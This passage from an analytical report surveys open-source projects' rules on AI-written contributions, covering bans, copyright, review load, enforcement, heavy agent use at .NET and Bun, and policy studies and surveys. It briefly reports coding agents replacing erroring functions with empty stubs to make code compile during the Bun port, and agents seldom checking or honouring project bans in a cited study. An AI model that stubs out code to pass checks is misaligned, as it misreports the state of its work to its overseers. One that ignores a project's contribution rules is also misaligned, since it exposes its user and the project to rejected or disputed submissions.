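| Project | Can she report the bug? | Can she submit the fix? |
|---|---|---|
| NLnet Labs | Yes, if she verifies it and discloses the LLM | Only as a suggestion in the report |
| OpenLDAP | Probably | No |
| OpenJDK | Yes, in her own words | No |
| NetBSD | Yes, since the rule covers only commits | Only with core's written approval |
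| Gentoo | Doubtful, since the rule covers all content | No |
| musl (draft) | Yes, with disclosure | No |
| GCC | Yes, after checking the LLM's output | Yes, if she marks it and a maintainer agrees |

### Oracle's two policies

GraalVM, a project of Oracle Labs, compiles and runs programs in Java and other languages. Oracle also backs OpenJDK, but OpenJDK's board doesn't govern GraalVM. In mid-April 2026, shortly after the OpenJDK ban, GraalVM clarified that it allows AI-assisted contributions. Under GraalVM's *For Contributors*, the human contributor is responsible for the whole submission and must answer reviewers' questions personally. Maintainers may reject a change that its contributor can't explain. According to InfoQ, the policy draws on the Linux kernel's but was looser from the start, because contributors don't have to name their tools. In June, the project added a style guide for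 AI assistants that write its documentation.

Contributors to OpenJDK and GraalVM sign the same Oracle Contributor Agreement, which requires them to own the rights they grant to Oracle. OpenJDK cites this requirement as a reason for its ban, since courts haven't settled who owns AI output. GraalVM accepts AI-assisted code if the contributor confirms that they own the rights. If a court ruled that contributors don't own AI output, Oracle would have the same problem with GraalVM's AI-assisted code that the ban is meant to prevent in OpenJDK.

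Sai Rahul Poruri, a critic of OpenJDK's ban who runs the Indian open-source organisation FOSS United, told Open Source For You that its real motive was intellectual property rather than review work or safety. The comparison with GraalVM doesn't help his case much, because GraalVM has the same legal exposure. GraalVM's reviewers presumably have limited time too. A likelier difference is how much harm a mistake could do. Critical systems depend on the Java development kit, as OpenJDK's policy states, and removing doubtful code from something so widely used would be very hard. The ban is also temporary while Oracle prepares a full policy for OpenJDK, and admitting AI-assisted code later would be much easier than removing it.

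### Copyright and provenance

Felker argues that contributors have no right to license a model's output, because models derive from large amounts of copyrighted work used without licence or attribution. Even musl's permissive MIT licence requires people to preserve copyright notices, which a model's output doesn't include. Gentoo's council worried that AI-generated code might infringe other people's copyright and weaken Gentoo's claims to its own. Weaker claims matter most to projects like GCC that use copyright to enforce the GPL.

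The usual response is to hold the contributor responsible. The Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* allows AI-generated code and tells contributors to check the tool's terms first. Those terms can establish whether the AI company claims any rights, but not whether the model copied someone else's code. Accountability rules, like OpenSSL's contract clauses, mostly determine who is to blame afterwards. They don't keep the code out, as Felker and the OpenJDK board want.

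But the copyright argument doesn't justify refusing every line. Chu's claim that LLM code is plagiarised by definition goes too far, since there are only a few sensible ways to add a missing null check. Felker concedes that most musl patches may be too small for copyright to apply. His other objection, that submitting code one didn't write is dishonest, doesn't fit contributors like Gottschall, who openly said he hadn't written his. GCC's 15-line threshold follows from the legal argument more closely than the stricter rules do, though it is an old rule of thumb that GNU projects chose for other purposes.

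### Review time

OpenJDK's policy also warns that large numbers of plausible but wrong patches would use up reviewers' time. Some projects that allow AI share this concern. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that also publishes software, finds LLM code exhausting to review, but accepts it if contributors understand the code and write the comments and documentation themselves. LLVM, a compiler project, asks contributors to label substantial AI-generated content and discourages them from passing reviewers' comments to an LLM.

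These requirements take up reviewers' time, because they have to read a patch and question its author before they learn that the author doesn't understand it. Felker could deal with Gottschall's patch in one sentence only because Gottschall had declared that he used AI, and people who send careless patches in bulk seldom do that. So a ban saves the most time on patches from careful contributors. It also creates work, since somebody at musl now has to solve the same problem without looking at the existing solution. That may take little extra effort for a small fix. Willy Tarreau of HAProxy, a widely used load balancer, remarked in the debate about GCC's policy that reviewing an AI-made fix can take almost as long as writing one.

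Tarreau was more concerned about who would answer bug reports on the code three years later. He had seen AI-generated submissions from throwaway accounts whose owners then disappeared. A ban would turn away such submitters if they admitted to using AI, but so would a narrower rule. OpenInfra, the foundation behind the OpenStack cloud software, rejects autonomous submissions with no identifiable person responsible for them and accepts AI-assisted ones that have one.

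### Quality and ethics

Gentoo's rationale describes LLM output as plausible-looking but often meaningless, and Felker's draft says that AI-written changes often introduce bugs into correct code. Both texts date from 2024, and the tools have improved a great deal since. In the GCC debate, a systemd developer argued that a competent programmer with a recent model now produces code that nobody can distinguish from handwritten code. The tools still make serious mistakes. For example, curl's maintainers found that a fix suggested by an AI scanner would have introduced a vulnerability. But maintainers can reject a patch when they find a mistake in it, with or without an AI policy. Concerns about quality therefore support a ban only if reviewers miss more mistakes in AI-written code than in other code. Reviewers missed a regression in Levin's kernel patch, but that is only one example.

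Gentoo's policy page also lists ethical objections: copyright violations in training, energy and water use, harm to employees, and help for spammers and scammers. Projects that allow AI mostly don't answer these. The Linux Foundation's guidance treats contributions as a matter of technical merit, which doesn't address them. Gentoo's refusal will hardly affect how much energy AI companies use, which is a better reply, but the council may simply not want to take part, and neither a better model nor a favourable court ruling would change that.

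These ethical objections also apply to AI bug-finding, which uses the same models. NLnet Labs, OpenJDK and GCC can consistently allow it because their policies rest on other grounds. Gentoo does raise ethical objections, and the broad wording of its policy suits them better.

### Enforcement

OpenJDK acknowledges in its policy that reliably telling AI-generated content from human work is, in general, "impossible". It asks reviewers to look for typical signs and otherwise relies on contributors' honesty. Each pull request now has a checkbox for contributors to confirm that it complies. Kevin, an OpenJDK developer, explained in an email that pull requests opened before the change stay blocked until their authors add the checkbox. The checkbox ensures that contributors have at least seen the rule and that anyone who breaks it has made an explicit false statement. It can't detect violations,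 and an agent that fills in the form may tick the box too.

Coding agents are unlikely to warn their users about a ban. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on 106 real issues from 49 repositories. About 30 of the issues came from projects that ban AI contributions. The agents had to produce commits and a pull request description, which stood in for a real submission. Without extra help, no agent declined any of the banned work. Agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 (3.5%) of the 347 runs where they would have had to find it themselves.

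The researchers then copied the ban into the instruction file that agents load automatically. GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs, and the other three agents never did. After the work was done, the researchers told the agents which clause they had broken and asked them to fix this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew most often, in 7 of 30 runs. Agents followed rules that only require disclosure more often, in 17 to 40% of unaided runs and in up to 77% when the instructions quoted the rule. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) tested eight kinds of project policy and also found that unaided agents complied least with those on AI contributions, at 15%.

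Each agent had about 30 runs, so small differences between agents mean little, and newer models may do better. Refusing is also a lot to expect of an agent whose user has just asked it for a patch. In practice a person still decides whether to submit the work, but if that person doesn't know about the ban, the agent probably won't mention it.

The breaches at musl and OpenLDAP became known because the submitters declared them. Gottschall might have had a normal review by leaving out one sentence. One participant in the GCC debate argued that unenforceable rules encourage people to lie when they punish those who tell the truth. Another replied that people who lie about their code have to keep answering questions about it, and eventually make a mistake. As with the kernel's tag, the prospect of such questions deters regular contributors more than people who send a single patch.

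Maintainers do discover some undeclared breaches. A maintainer of manual pages, who has enforced a rule against AI, reported in the same debate that the contributors he confronted admitted using it. Some rewrote their patches by hand and others left. He finds AI use by newcomers easy to spot in anything non-trivial. This seems to contradict the systemd developer, but both may be right, because a maintainer never learns about the good AI-written patches he accepted as human work. The contributors' admissions show that people break such rules, but not how often.

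Some AI-assisted code also got into GCC before the project had a policy. In the discussion that preceded the policy, the contributor Christopher Albert linked to a list of his commits to GCC's main branch and said he had used some LLM assistance for all of them (GCC Newspaper's *Policy on use of LLM tools and bug fixes* (2026)). The policy makes no provision for removing earlier code. GCC will review the policy by the start of 2027. Gentoo's council may likewise reconsider its ban if a tool appears that avoids its concerns.

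### Code that a ban doesn't reach

A project that refuses AI-generated code can't control how other projects write the software it needs, so Gentoo's policy exempts packages for software whose developers use AI. A Gentoo user who installs kernel 7.3 gets every AI-assisted commit in it, even though Gentoo doesn't let contributors use AI to write the package's build instructions.

GCC's policy exempts code imported from elsewhere, including libsanitizer, a library for detecting memory errors. Libsanitizer comes from LLVM, which accepts AI-generated contributions. LLVM asks contributors to label these to help reviewers, not to track which parts of the project a model generated, so GCC's maintainers can't rely on the labels to filter out such code.

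NetBSD's guidelines have no such exemption, although its source tree includes both GCC and OpenSSL. Read literally, the rule would require core's written approval before developers import an OpenSSL release with declared AI-assisted commits. NLnet Labs and OpenLDAP don't face that question because they don't copy OpenSSL into their repositories. But Unbound and OpenLDAP normally use OpenSSL for encrypted connections, so a flaw in its AI-written code could still expose their users. Even musl, which needs no other library, depends on a compiler to build it and a kernel to run it.

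This also limits a broader argument for refusal, made in a heise online commentary, that if some projects stick to human programming, the world's software won't become an LLM-generated monoculture that nobody can understand any more. That diversity helps when users can switch from one project to another. For example, an LLM's characteristic mistake might affect the Linux kernel but not NetBSD's. Diversity doesn't help when the projects share a component, because NetBSD and most Linux distributions would get the same faulty version of OpenSSL.

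## Projects where agents write a large share of the code

Gentoo and OpenLDAP reject AI-written patches, but a few other widely used projects routinely give work to coding agents. Most of the clear examples among core dependencies are Microsoft projects. Microsoft's .NET platform runs programs written in C# and other languages, and developers get its libraries from the NuGet registry. In the year to July 2026, the scan of 5,682 critical repositories found marks of AI use on 2,842 of 41,523 commits to NuGet packages, or 6.84%, the highest share of any large registry.

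Six Microsoft-linked GitHub owners, including "dotnet" and "azure", supplied 2,716 of those 2,842 commits. The share is about 10% among these owners' commits and 0.88% among the rest. An agent's own account appears on 2,634 of the 2,716, which is more than half of all commits with an agent account in the scan. The NuGet figure therefore reflects one company's use of its own product and is weak evidence about .NET programmers in general.

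### The Copilot agent in .NET

In March 2026 Microsoft published a long account of how its engineers had used GitHub Copilot's coding agent since May 2025. Stephen Toub, who wrote it, works on dotnet/runtime, the repository for .NET's core libraries, compilers and memory management. The agent opens a pull request only after a maintainer gives it a task, and it writes the change on a cloud server. Microsoft sells Copilot and has an interest in good results, but the pull requests are public, so anyone can recount them.

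| Opened by | Opened | Merged | Closed unmerged | Still open | Merged, of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft staff | 3,082 | 2,556 | 377 | 149 | 87.1% |
| Other people | 1,411 | 1,029 | 262 | 120 | 79.7% |
| Copilot agent | 878 | 535 | 253 | 90 | 67.9% |

Other bots, which mostly update dependencies, opened another 810. The agent produced about 11% of everything merged. Its merged changes added about 95,000 lines, equal to about 0.7% of the repository's 14 million. Two-thirds of the added lines were tests, and less than a third were code that ships to users.

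Toub had Claude Opus 4.6 sort the 253 rejected pull requests by cause. In 41 cases the approach was wrong, and in 32 another pull request had replaced the agent's. The biggest group, 112, were drafts that expired because nobody reviewed them within 30 days. Toub blames the team's backlog for these, not the agent. That may be too generous, since a draft would also expire if a maintainer glanced at it, found it poor and moved on. Some rejections were useful. The agent once tightened the rules for regular expressions as an issue had requested, and Toub saw from the tests it had to change that the existing behaviour was deliberate.

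People reviewed the agent's work more heavily than each other's. A merged pull request from the agent had a median of ten comments, compared with seven for a human one. Maintainers pushed their own commits to 52% of the agent's merged pull requests, while only 10% of human ones got commits from a second person. A change that a scan credits to an agent may therefore contain a fair amount of human code. About 30% of the agent's merged pull requests had no further commits after a person first commented, and 62 of these had no written human comment, though someone still had to approve them.

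The team later reverted 3 of the agent's 535 merged changes and 33 of the 4,251 others. The two rates are too close, and the numbers too small, to show a difference. Revert counts also leave out faults that nobody noticed. Toub says the agent sometimes makes a mistake that would be harder to notice, writing a test that treats an existing bug as correct behaviour. A later fix for the bug then looks like a regression.

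Reviewers were short of time here too. Toub opened nine pull requests from his phone on a flight in January, and he estimated that they created five to nine hours of review work for his colleagues. Three were still open a week later, although he had been pressing people to review them. He and one other maintainer wrote 36% of all human comments on the agent's pull requests. An AI now also reviews every pull request automatically, and Toub wants to improve these reviews so that people can concentrate on design.

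The agent's first month went badly, and publicly. Its firewall blocked packages needed to build .NET, and the repository had no instructions for it, so it submitted code it had never compiled. The merge rate was 38% for pull requests opened before the team fixed this and 69% for those opened afterwards. Toub concludes that preparation matters more than the model. But the 38% is based on at most two dozen pull requests. The monthly rate stayed near 60% from August to October and settled around 70% from November, when newer models were available and the team had learned which tasks to assign. Letting the agent build its code probably explains the recovery from the first month, but it may not explain the later gain.

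Pull requests from the agent's account also make up only part of the AI use in .NET. Toub writes that most of the pull requests he submits under his own name involve significant AI help. Based on conversations with teammates, he believes pull requests without any AI help are now a minority.

### Short bursts

Some projects used agents heavily for a month and then almost stopped. The Azure SDK for .NET, a set of libraries for Microsoft's cloud services, had 275 agent commits in February 2026 and 28 in March. isort, a small tool that sorts import lines in Python files, had 49 in March and none after that.

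Microsoft was still using the agent in March, when it opened 140 pull requests in dotnet/runtime in the first 22 days, after 196 in all of February. One person can cause a burst of agent pull requests. One Saturday in October 2025, Toub spent an hour assigning more than 20 old issues to the agent from his phone. He was responsible for 48 of its 86 pull requests to dotnet/runtime that month and for five in November.

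A project may also run out of suitable jobs for an agent. In dotnet/runtime the agent did best at removing obsolete code, with 85% merged, and worst at improving performance, with 55%, but a project has only so much obsolete code to remove. It is a guess that this happened at isort, but an annual share could come from either a single clean-up or steady use.

### go-git and ESP-IDF

go-git is a version of git written as a library in the Go language, so that other programs can read and change repositories. Its users include the infrastructure tool Pulumi and two projects in the Kubernetes world, Prow and Flux, according to go-git's README. In the scan, 269 of its 731 commits carried a mark of AI use, or 37%.

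Only 12 of the 269 have an agent as author or an AI tool as co-author. The rest have an Assisted-by trailer or a tool's own attribution line, so people submitted them and disclosed the help. Without those lines, the same amount of AI use would have given go-git a share under 2%. Its high share reflects both heavy use and a good habit of disclosure, and the two are hard to separate.

The marked commits may come from very few people. Figures from ecosyste.ms, a site that collects data on open-source packages, imply that one person made about 39% of go-git's commits in the past year. If that person always adds the trailer, most of the marked commits could be theirs.

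go-git's README lists the project's backers, including Entire, which pays for maintenance and new features, but doesn't mention AI. SiliconANGLE's *Ex-GitHub chief's Entire opens distributed Git network for the AI agent era* (2026) describes Entire as a startup, founded by GitHub's former chief executive, that builds a git network for coding agents. Entire's weekly bulletin (Entire, 2026) reports progress on go-git alongside the company's own products. go-git also has an AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents. These facts make heavy AI use unsurprising, but they are circumstantial evidence about why contributors use it.

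ESP-IDF is Espressif's development kit for programming its microcontrollers, the small processors in devices such as smart plugs. RedMonk's *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* counted marked commits in fifteen important projects during the first half of 2026 and found that two projects supplied 73% of them. A repeat of the count identified the two as ESP-IDF and OpenSSL, with 71 marked commits between them. ESP-IDF's use looks heavy only in comparison with projects that declare almost none, so the count is not evidence that agents write a large share of its code. RedMonk suggests that such differences come from local factors, such as a project's policy, its tools or one enthusiastic maintainer.

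### Bun

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, bundles and tests them, and installs their packages. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate its 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the port took 11 days and used about 50 automated workflows, with Sumner as the only supervising engineer. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an Anthropic model that had not yet been released.

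He wanted Rust because Bun kept leaking memory and crashing. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems, whereas Zig relies on the programmer to free memory correctly.

The port began with about three hours of discussion, which Claude turned into a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust. A separate workflow determined how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. For each file, one instance of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. Sumner tried this method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 instances were running at once.

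None of the code compiled at first. The agents worked through some 16,000 compiler errors, then got Bun's commands to start, then fixed failing tests until the whole suite passed on six platforms. Along the way, some agents ran git commands that interfered with the others' work. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, the agents replaced the functions that had errors with empty stubs. Each time, he changed the instructions and had the agents redo the work, and he rarely fixed code by hand.

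The branch had 6,502 non-merge commits, about a third as many as the entire Linux 7.3 cycle, and the merge added about a million lines. Sumner puts the cost at around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and guesses that three engineers would have needed a year. Nobody could have read a million lines in the time the work took. Sumner read many of them next to the Zig originals and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies, but he relied mainly on the tests. The tests make over a million checks, and because they are written in TypeScript, they could run against either version of Bun.

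By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, all since fixed. One involved a function that the Zig code called inside an assertion, a check that a condition holds. Zig runs that function in every build, but the similar-looking Rust command skips it in the version that users get. As a result, part of the development server worked in developers' test builds but not in the users' version. Two AI reviewers per file and a million checks missed this. Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes.

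Bun's command-line tool gets over 22 million downloads a month, and the coding agents Claude Code and OpenCode run on it. Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. Willison confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code. The Rust version had not yet had a stable release then, so Anthropic gave it to Claude Code's users before most of Bun's own users had it.

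If Bun went wrong, many developers could go back to Node.js, the older program whose interfaces it imitates. Software that depends on glibc or libcurl can seldom switch so easily. The port also left the core libraries that Bun builds on, such as SQLite and BoringSSL, a fork of OpenSSL, in C and C++. The task was unusual too, because the agents had a working original to copy and a way to test the copy. It therefore provides little evidence of how well they would design a new feature for OpenSSL or write a kernel driver for hardware that they can't run.

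### What the heavy users have in common

Microsoft's .NET projects and Bun each have paid staff, large test suites and an owner that sells coding agents. go-git resembles them less closely. A company in the agent business supports it financially, but it is unclear how many of its contributors are paid. Its tests include fuzzing, which feeds a program many unexpected inputs. deps.dev's *go-git/go-git* reports that fuzzing reached about three-quarters of the roughly 5,000 lines measured.

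The evidence is best for tests, provided that the agent can run them. dotnet/runtime had the same tests in its first month with the agent as later, but the agent couldn't use them at first because it couldn't build the code. At the time of Toub's account, the agent still ran only on Linux, so staff mostly avoided giving it Windows-specific work. The Bun port would have been reckless without the tests.

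Still, none of this explains why some teams use agents so much more than others. Microsoft gives figures for seven repositories that its .NET team maintains, all with the same agent available:

| Repository | Agent's share of pull requests | Merged, of those decided |
|---|---|---|
| MCP C# SDK | 34% | 77% |
| Aspire | 32% | 65% |
| Extensions | 22% | 80% |
| dotnet/runtime | 14% | 68% |
| ASP.NET Core | 14% | 71% |
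| Entity Framework Core | 11% | 69% |
| Roslyn | 9% | 75% |

The teams that used the agent most did not consistently get better results from it. Aspire, one of the three heaviest users, had the lowest merge rate of the seven projects, and Roslyn, which used the agent least, had one of the higher rates. The three heaviest users are also the newer codebases: Aspire began in 2023 and the MCP kit in 2025. If newness encourages use, core dependencies may use agents less, since most of them are old.

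OpenJDK fits this explanation least well. Oracle pays many of its developers and the project has extensive tests, yet OpenJDK bans AI-generated code, while Oracle's GraalVM accepts it. Paid staff and good tests may make heavy agent use practical, but maintainers still have to want it. Company tools probably have more influence on whether they do. These tools also affect counts of agent code, because Copilot's cloud agent works under its own account and marks its commits automatically.

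These projects were also chosen because their agent use is high or well documented, so the traits they have in common might be just as common among projects that hardly use agents. A fairer test would compare them with projects of similar age, staffing and test coverage that declare little agent use. The explanation would be weaker if there were many such projects, or if a volunteer project with few tests and no company behind it kept up an agent share like go-git's for a year. isort's one busy month is too short to count as such a case.

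## How typical these rules are: policy studies and a maintainer survey

The projects described so far stand out for their importance, their bans or their heavy use of agents, so they can't show what rules open-source projects usually have. In 2026 two groups of researchers collected policies from a few hundred projects, and the Linux Foundation surveyed contributors and maintainers. Most of the policies allow AI-assisted code on conditions, as OpenSSL's does. But most projects seem to have no written policy, and none of this research sampled core dependencies specifically.

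### What 281 policies allow

*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) searched the 2,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars, excluding copies of other projects and repositories with fewer than 100 commits or none in 2026. The researchers looked for rules about AI in dedicated policy files, contribution guides and the files that instruct coding agents. They found candidates by keyword, then read them and discarded those that mentioned AI for other reasons. This left 245 repositories with a policy, or about 12%. They then added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel, OpenJDK and the Apache Software Foundation, for a total of 281.

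The three authors classified every policy on six dimensions:

| Dimension | Rules found | No rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI in code contributions | 83.3% permit or encourage it, 14.9% forbid it | 1.8% |
| AI in communication | 14.6% permit or encourage it, 27.8% forbid it | 57.7% |
| AI in issues, bug reports and security reports | 16.7% permit or encourage it, 14.6% forbid it | 68.7% |
| Disclosure of AI use | 48.8% require it, 4.6% state that it isn't required | 46.6% |
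| Accountability | 43.4% assign it to the human contributor | 56.6% |
| Human involvement | 67.3% require a high level, 3.2% a medium or low one | 29.5% |

The kernel, OpenSSL and GraalVM are typical in requiring a high level of human involvement, which means that contributors have to understand, review, test or explain what they submit. curl's preference for people to write in their own words is also fairly common. Among policies that cover communication, nearly twice as many forbid AI as allow it, and the database project DuckDB warns that it may hide comments that seem to be AI-written. Only fifteen policies forbid AI for every kind of contribution, as Gentoo's does.

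Hora and colleagues conclude that autonomous agents "remain largely forbidden". Only 26 of the policies, about 9%, ban such agents as a measure against slop. The conclusion is still reasonable, because two-thirds of the policies require human involvement, and an unsupervised agent could hardly meet that requirement.

Each author classified a third of the policies. As a check, two of them independently classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 162 of 180 labels, or 90%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, since a few labels are very common. But even if one label in ten were wrong, correcting the errors would not make the 83 to 15 result close.

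Selecting repositories by stars is a more serious limitation. It brings in yt-dlp, a video downloader that little other software needs, while musl, NetBSD and OpenLDAP are developed outside GitHub. The 36 additions partly make up for this, though the researchers picked them for being well known. The repositories with policies also have a median of 328 contributors, while many core dependencies are small libraries with only a few. The 83.3% describes policies in popular projects well, but the figure for core dependencies could be quite different.

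### What contributors have to disclose

The 137 policies that require disclosure often don't specify where it should go. Hora and colleagues found 105 named locations, of which 68 were pull request descriptions, 28 were commit messages, and the rest were mostly issue descriptions. Only about 10% of all 281 policies therefore specify disclosure in the commit message. GitHub keeps pull request descriptions outside the git history, so a script that reads only commits will miss disclosures that contributors put there as the project asked.

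Policies also differ in what contributors must disclose. The most common requirement, in 56 policies, is a description of how the contributor used AI, which the kernel's tag had no room for. Forty policies require the name of the tool, sixteen the extent of its use and only nine the model version. OpenSSL's trailer, which names the tool and the model, is therefore unusually detailed.

Some of the rules conflict. RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, asks for an Assisted-by trailer naming the tool and model, and forbids the Co-authored-by trailer that many coding agents add. The widely used Python library requests allows AI-assisted code but tells contributors to remove any LLM co-author tags. If everyone obeyed, a scan for those tags would find none in requests, however much AI its contributors used.

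Many policies require disclosure only for "significant" or "substantial" AI use without defining the term. The policy of the game engine Godot does define it and, much like GCC's, presumes that changes under 15 lines are trivial. A few projects explicitly don't ask for disclosure. The database project ClickHouse tells contributors that AI is a normal tool like an editor or a keyboard, which is similar to Torvalds's argument against the kernel's tag.

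Support for disclosure may be more widespread than rules requiring it. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, surveyed people in its projects. Over half thought contributors should always have to disclose AI assistance, and another 20% thought they should have to in specific cases.

### How the policies change

To see how policies develop, Hora and colleagues followed 92 dedicated policy files from the 10,000 most popular repositories. Projects had created eight of these files in 2025 and 84 in 2026. About half had changed since they were created, and the median length of the changed files grew from 45 lines to 50.

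Only 31 of the 196 commits to these files had a message that clearly explained the change. Eight of those 31 tightened quality controls, for example by requiring proof that an AI-assisted change works. Seven dealt with disclosure, five with human accountability and five with making the policy easier to find. Three restricted AI use and three extended the policy to new areas, such as AI-written reviews. Two of the three commits that restricted AI use have identical messages, so they may come from the same project or from closely related ones.

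That is too little to show whether policies are getting stricter overall. Some projects have also relaxed their rules. NetBox, which network engineers use to document their equipment, dropped its ban on AI-generated pull requests and wrote instructions for agents instead. Fewer than 1% of the 10,000 repositories had a dedicated file, and projects that keep one may revise their rules more often than those with a single paragraph in a contribution guide.

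These policies change so fast that any count of them is soon out of date. For example, the kernel project still asked for a tag when Hora and colleagues classified its policy.

### Why the May figures differ

Two of the three authors had published a smaller study in May, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026). It found 118 policies in the 1,000 most popular repositories. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 22% discouraged them. Just over half (51%) required disclosure, and 74% required a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews and understands the AI's work.

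The September paper presents the rise from 78% to 83.3% as a sign that projects are not moving towards restriction, but the two studies used different categories. In May the researchers counted policies that discouraged AI, and in September they counted those that forbade it. Mastodon, the social network software, was in the "discouraged" group in May because its policy said "We generally do not encourage AI-assisted contributions". A policy like that forbids nothing, so it would probably count as permissive under the September categories.

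The shares in the positive categories differed even more. In May, 51% of policies "welcomed" AI, including TypeScript's, which only calls AI tools acceptable. In September, 7.1% "encouraged" it. Most of the difference must come from the definitions, because maintainers are very unlikely to have lost that much enthusiasm in a few months while banning AI less often.

The sample also changed, doubling in size and adding less popular repositories, policies in agent instruction files, and the 36 hand-picked projects. At the May rate, 219 of the 281 policies would have been permissive. The researchers found 234, a difference of 15, and a few borderline cases like Mastodon's could account for much of it. Measuring a trend would require applying the same categories to the same repositories at both dates.

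The difference between the disclosure figures, 51% and 48.8%, is probably too small to matter. The drop from 74% to 67.3% for human involvement may again come from the wording, since the September figure includes only policies that require a high level of involvement.

### The reasons behind the rules

In *You can contribute if you*, Robles and German (2026) asked why projects adopt such rules. They combined the 118 policies from the May study with a list of 106 projects that volunteers had compiled. Fifteen projects were on both lists, which left 209. They read twelve policies themselves to develop a set of questions, then had Claude Code answer the questions for every project. They checked all the answers by hand because the model had put some projects in the wrong category.

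Their explanation is that before AI, preparing a contribution took so much work that many people gave up before submitting anything, so a submission showed that its author had made an effort. Even if the patch was weak, a maintainer could reasonably spend time teaching its author, who might become a regular contributor. Now someone with an AI tool can produce a plausible patch in minutes, so maintainers get more submissions and learn less about the people who send them.

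Robles and German conclude from the policies that projects want to protect maintainers' attention, contributors' accountability, meaningful conversations during review, legal safety, code quality and newcomers' chance to learn. Most of these came up in the cases above.

Learning, a reason that didn't come up in those cases, explains the two identical restrictions in the September study. They "disallow AI usage" for issues that are labelled as easy and come with instructions. Projects usually write up easy tasks this way to give beginners practice, and a beginner who passes the task to an agent learns very little. An agent could presumably fix such issues well, so concerns about quality don't explain the rule.

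The framework is more useful as a list of possible reasons than as evidence of how common each one is. Robles and German wanted a varied collection and did not try to make it representative. They also drew partly on their own discussion of how open source works, and included concerns they had not seen in any policy. Two of their six example projects, the file server copyparty and GNOME's Adwaita, ban AI. Both refer to the health of their communities and neither mentions copyright, which was central at musl, NetBSD and OpenJDK. Core projects may worry more about the law because so much other software would inherit a legal problem, but two examples are too few to establish that.

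Lists of notable policies can't show how many comparable projects have none. One such list, RedMonk's *Generative AI policy landscape in open source* (2026), began with 32 organisations and grew to about 70, including the kernel, Gentoo and curl. It covers more of the projects that matter here than a ranking by stars does.

### Why "83% permit" and "35% permit" can both be right

In October 2026, the Linux Foundation published a survey of 234 respondents, with Red Hat as the main sponsor, that included a question about projects' AI policies. According to *Red Hat Funded a Report* (Rudra, 2026), 119 respondents answered that question. Of these, 35% said their project had a formal policy permitting AI use, 10% said it banned AI contributions, 23% said it planned to write a policy, and 32% said it had no policy and no plans to write one.

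The 83% is a share of policies, whereas the 35% is a share of all survey answers, including those from projects without a policy. In the survey, 45% had a policy of either kind, so the comparable share is 35 out of 45, or 78%, which is the same as the May figure and close to the September one.

| | May study | September study | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined | 1,000 repositories | 2,000 repositories | 119 answers |
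| Had a policy | 12% | 12% | 45% |
| Allowed AI, of those with a policy | 78% | 83% | 78% |
| Allowed AI by policy, of all examined | 9% | 10–12% | 35% |

The September figure of 83% includes the 36 added projects. The range below it accounts for the unknown number of permissive projects among those 36. By the same reasoning, at most 2% of the 2,000 popular repositories had a policy forbidding AI in code.

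The main disagreement is over how many projects have any policy, 12% or 45%. Part of the gap may come from the researchers' search, which could miss rules on a project's own website or in a foundation's general guidance. The rest probably comes from who answered the survey. The Linux Foundation recruited through its newsletters, social media and partners such as Red Hat, so it mostly reached people in projects backed by companies or foundations. According to the foundation's invitation page, *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development*, the survey took 15 to 20 minutes and came with a discount on the foundation's courses. People who don't use AI were welcome to respond, but those with a strong interest in the subject had more reason to take part.

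The survey also counted people rather than projects, so several respondents may work on the same large project. The 10% with bans are only about twelve people. Even in a random sample of 119, the 35% figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

Projects without a policy may still accept AI-assisted code, as the kernel did with Levin's patch before it had a rule. The share of projects that accept such code in practice is therefore probably well above 35%, but neither the studies nor the survey measured it.

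The survey in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) found that 76% of existing policies require disclosure, compared with 48.8% of those in the September study. The survey figure may leave out bans, but even among the study's policies that don't forbid AI code, the share can't exceed 57%. Respondents may also have remembered informal expectations as rules, or come from projects with stricter policies. On 26 October, Carter recommended that other projects adopt the kernel's Assisted-by trailer, which the kernel's maintainers had agreed to drop eighteen days earlier.

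### What maintainers say about slop and review

Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI submissions, rising to 31% for projects with more than 50 contributors. The 25% figure is based on the impressions of 111 people. Nobody counted pull requests or gave respondents a common standard for low quality, and a maintainer who has just closed three bad ones may well guess too high. If the figure is a simple average, a project with ten pull requests a month counts as much as one with a thousand, so the share across all pull requests could be closer to 31%. Stoakes estimated half for his part of the kernel, but he was describing one overloaded area.

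Maintainers notice when they have more to do, so their reports of growing workloads are more credible than the exact percentages. In the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, 59% of maintainers report more contributions. In large projects, 69% do, and 64% say that AI-assisted contributions have made reviews longer.

This seems to conflict with the report in Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* that people who use AI say it reduces their review time by more than 40%. Both can be true if maintainers get through each patch faster but have so many more to read that every patch waits longer. The people who save time may also be different from those whose reviews have become longer.

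The survey shows that burnout and code quality are both common concerns among maintainers of large projects, at 63% and 60%. Carter writes that burnout has displaced code quality as the main concern, but probably fewer than a hundred of these maintainers answered, in which case the difference is three people at most.

Maintainers often use AI themselves to deal with the load. Carter reports that 77% of maintainers use it to summarise complicated code, find bugs or look for security flaws, so the AI reviewers at curl and in kernel networking are not unusual. Checks on whether and how contributors used AI are weak. About a quarter of projects have none, and others rely on reading the code or knowing the contributor.

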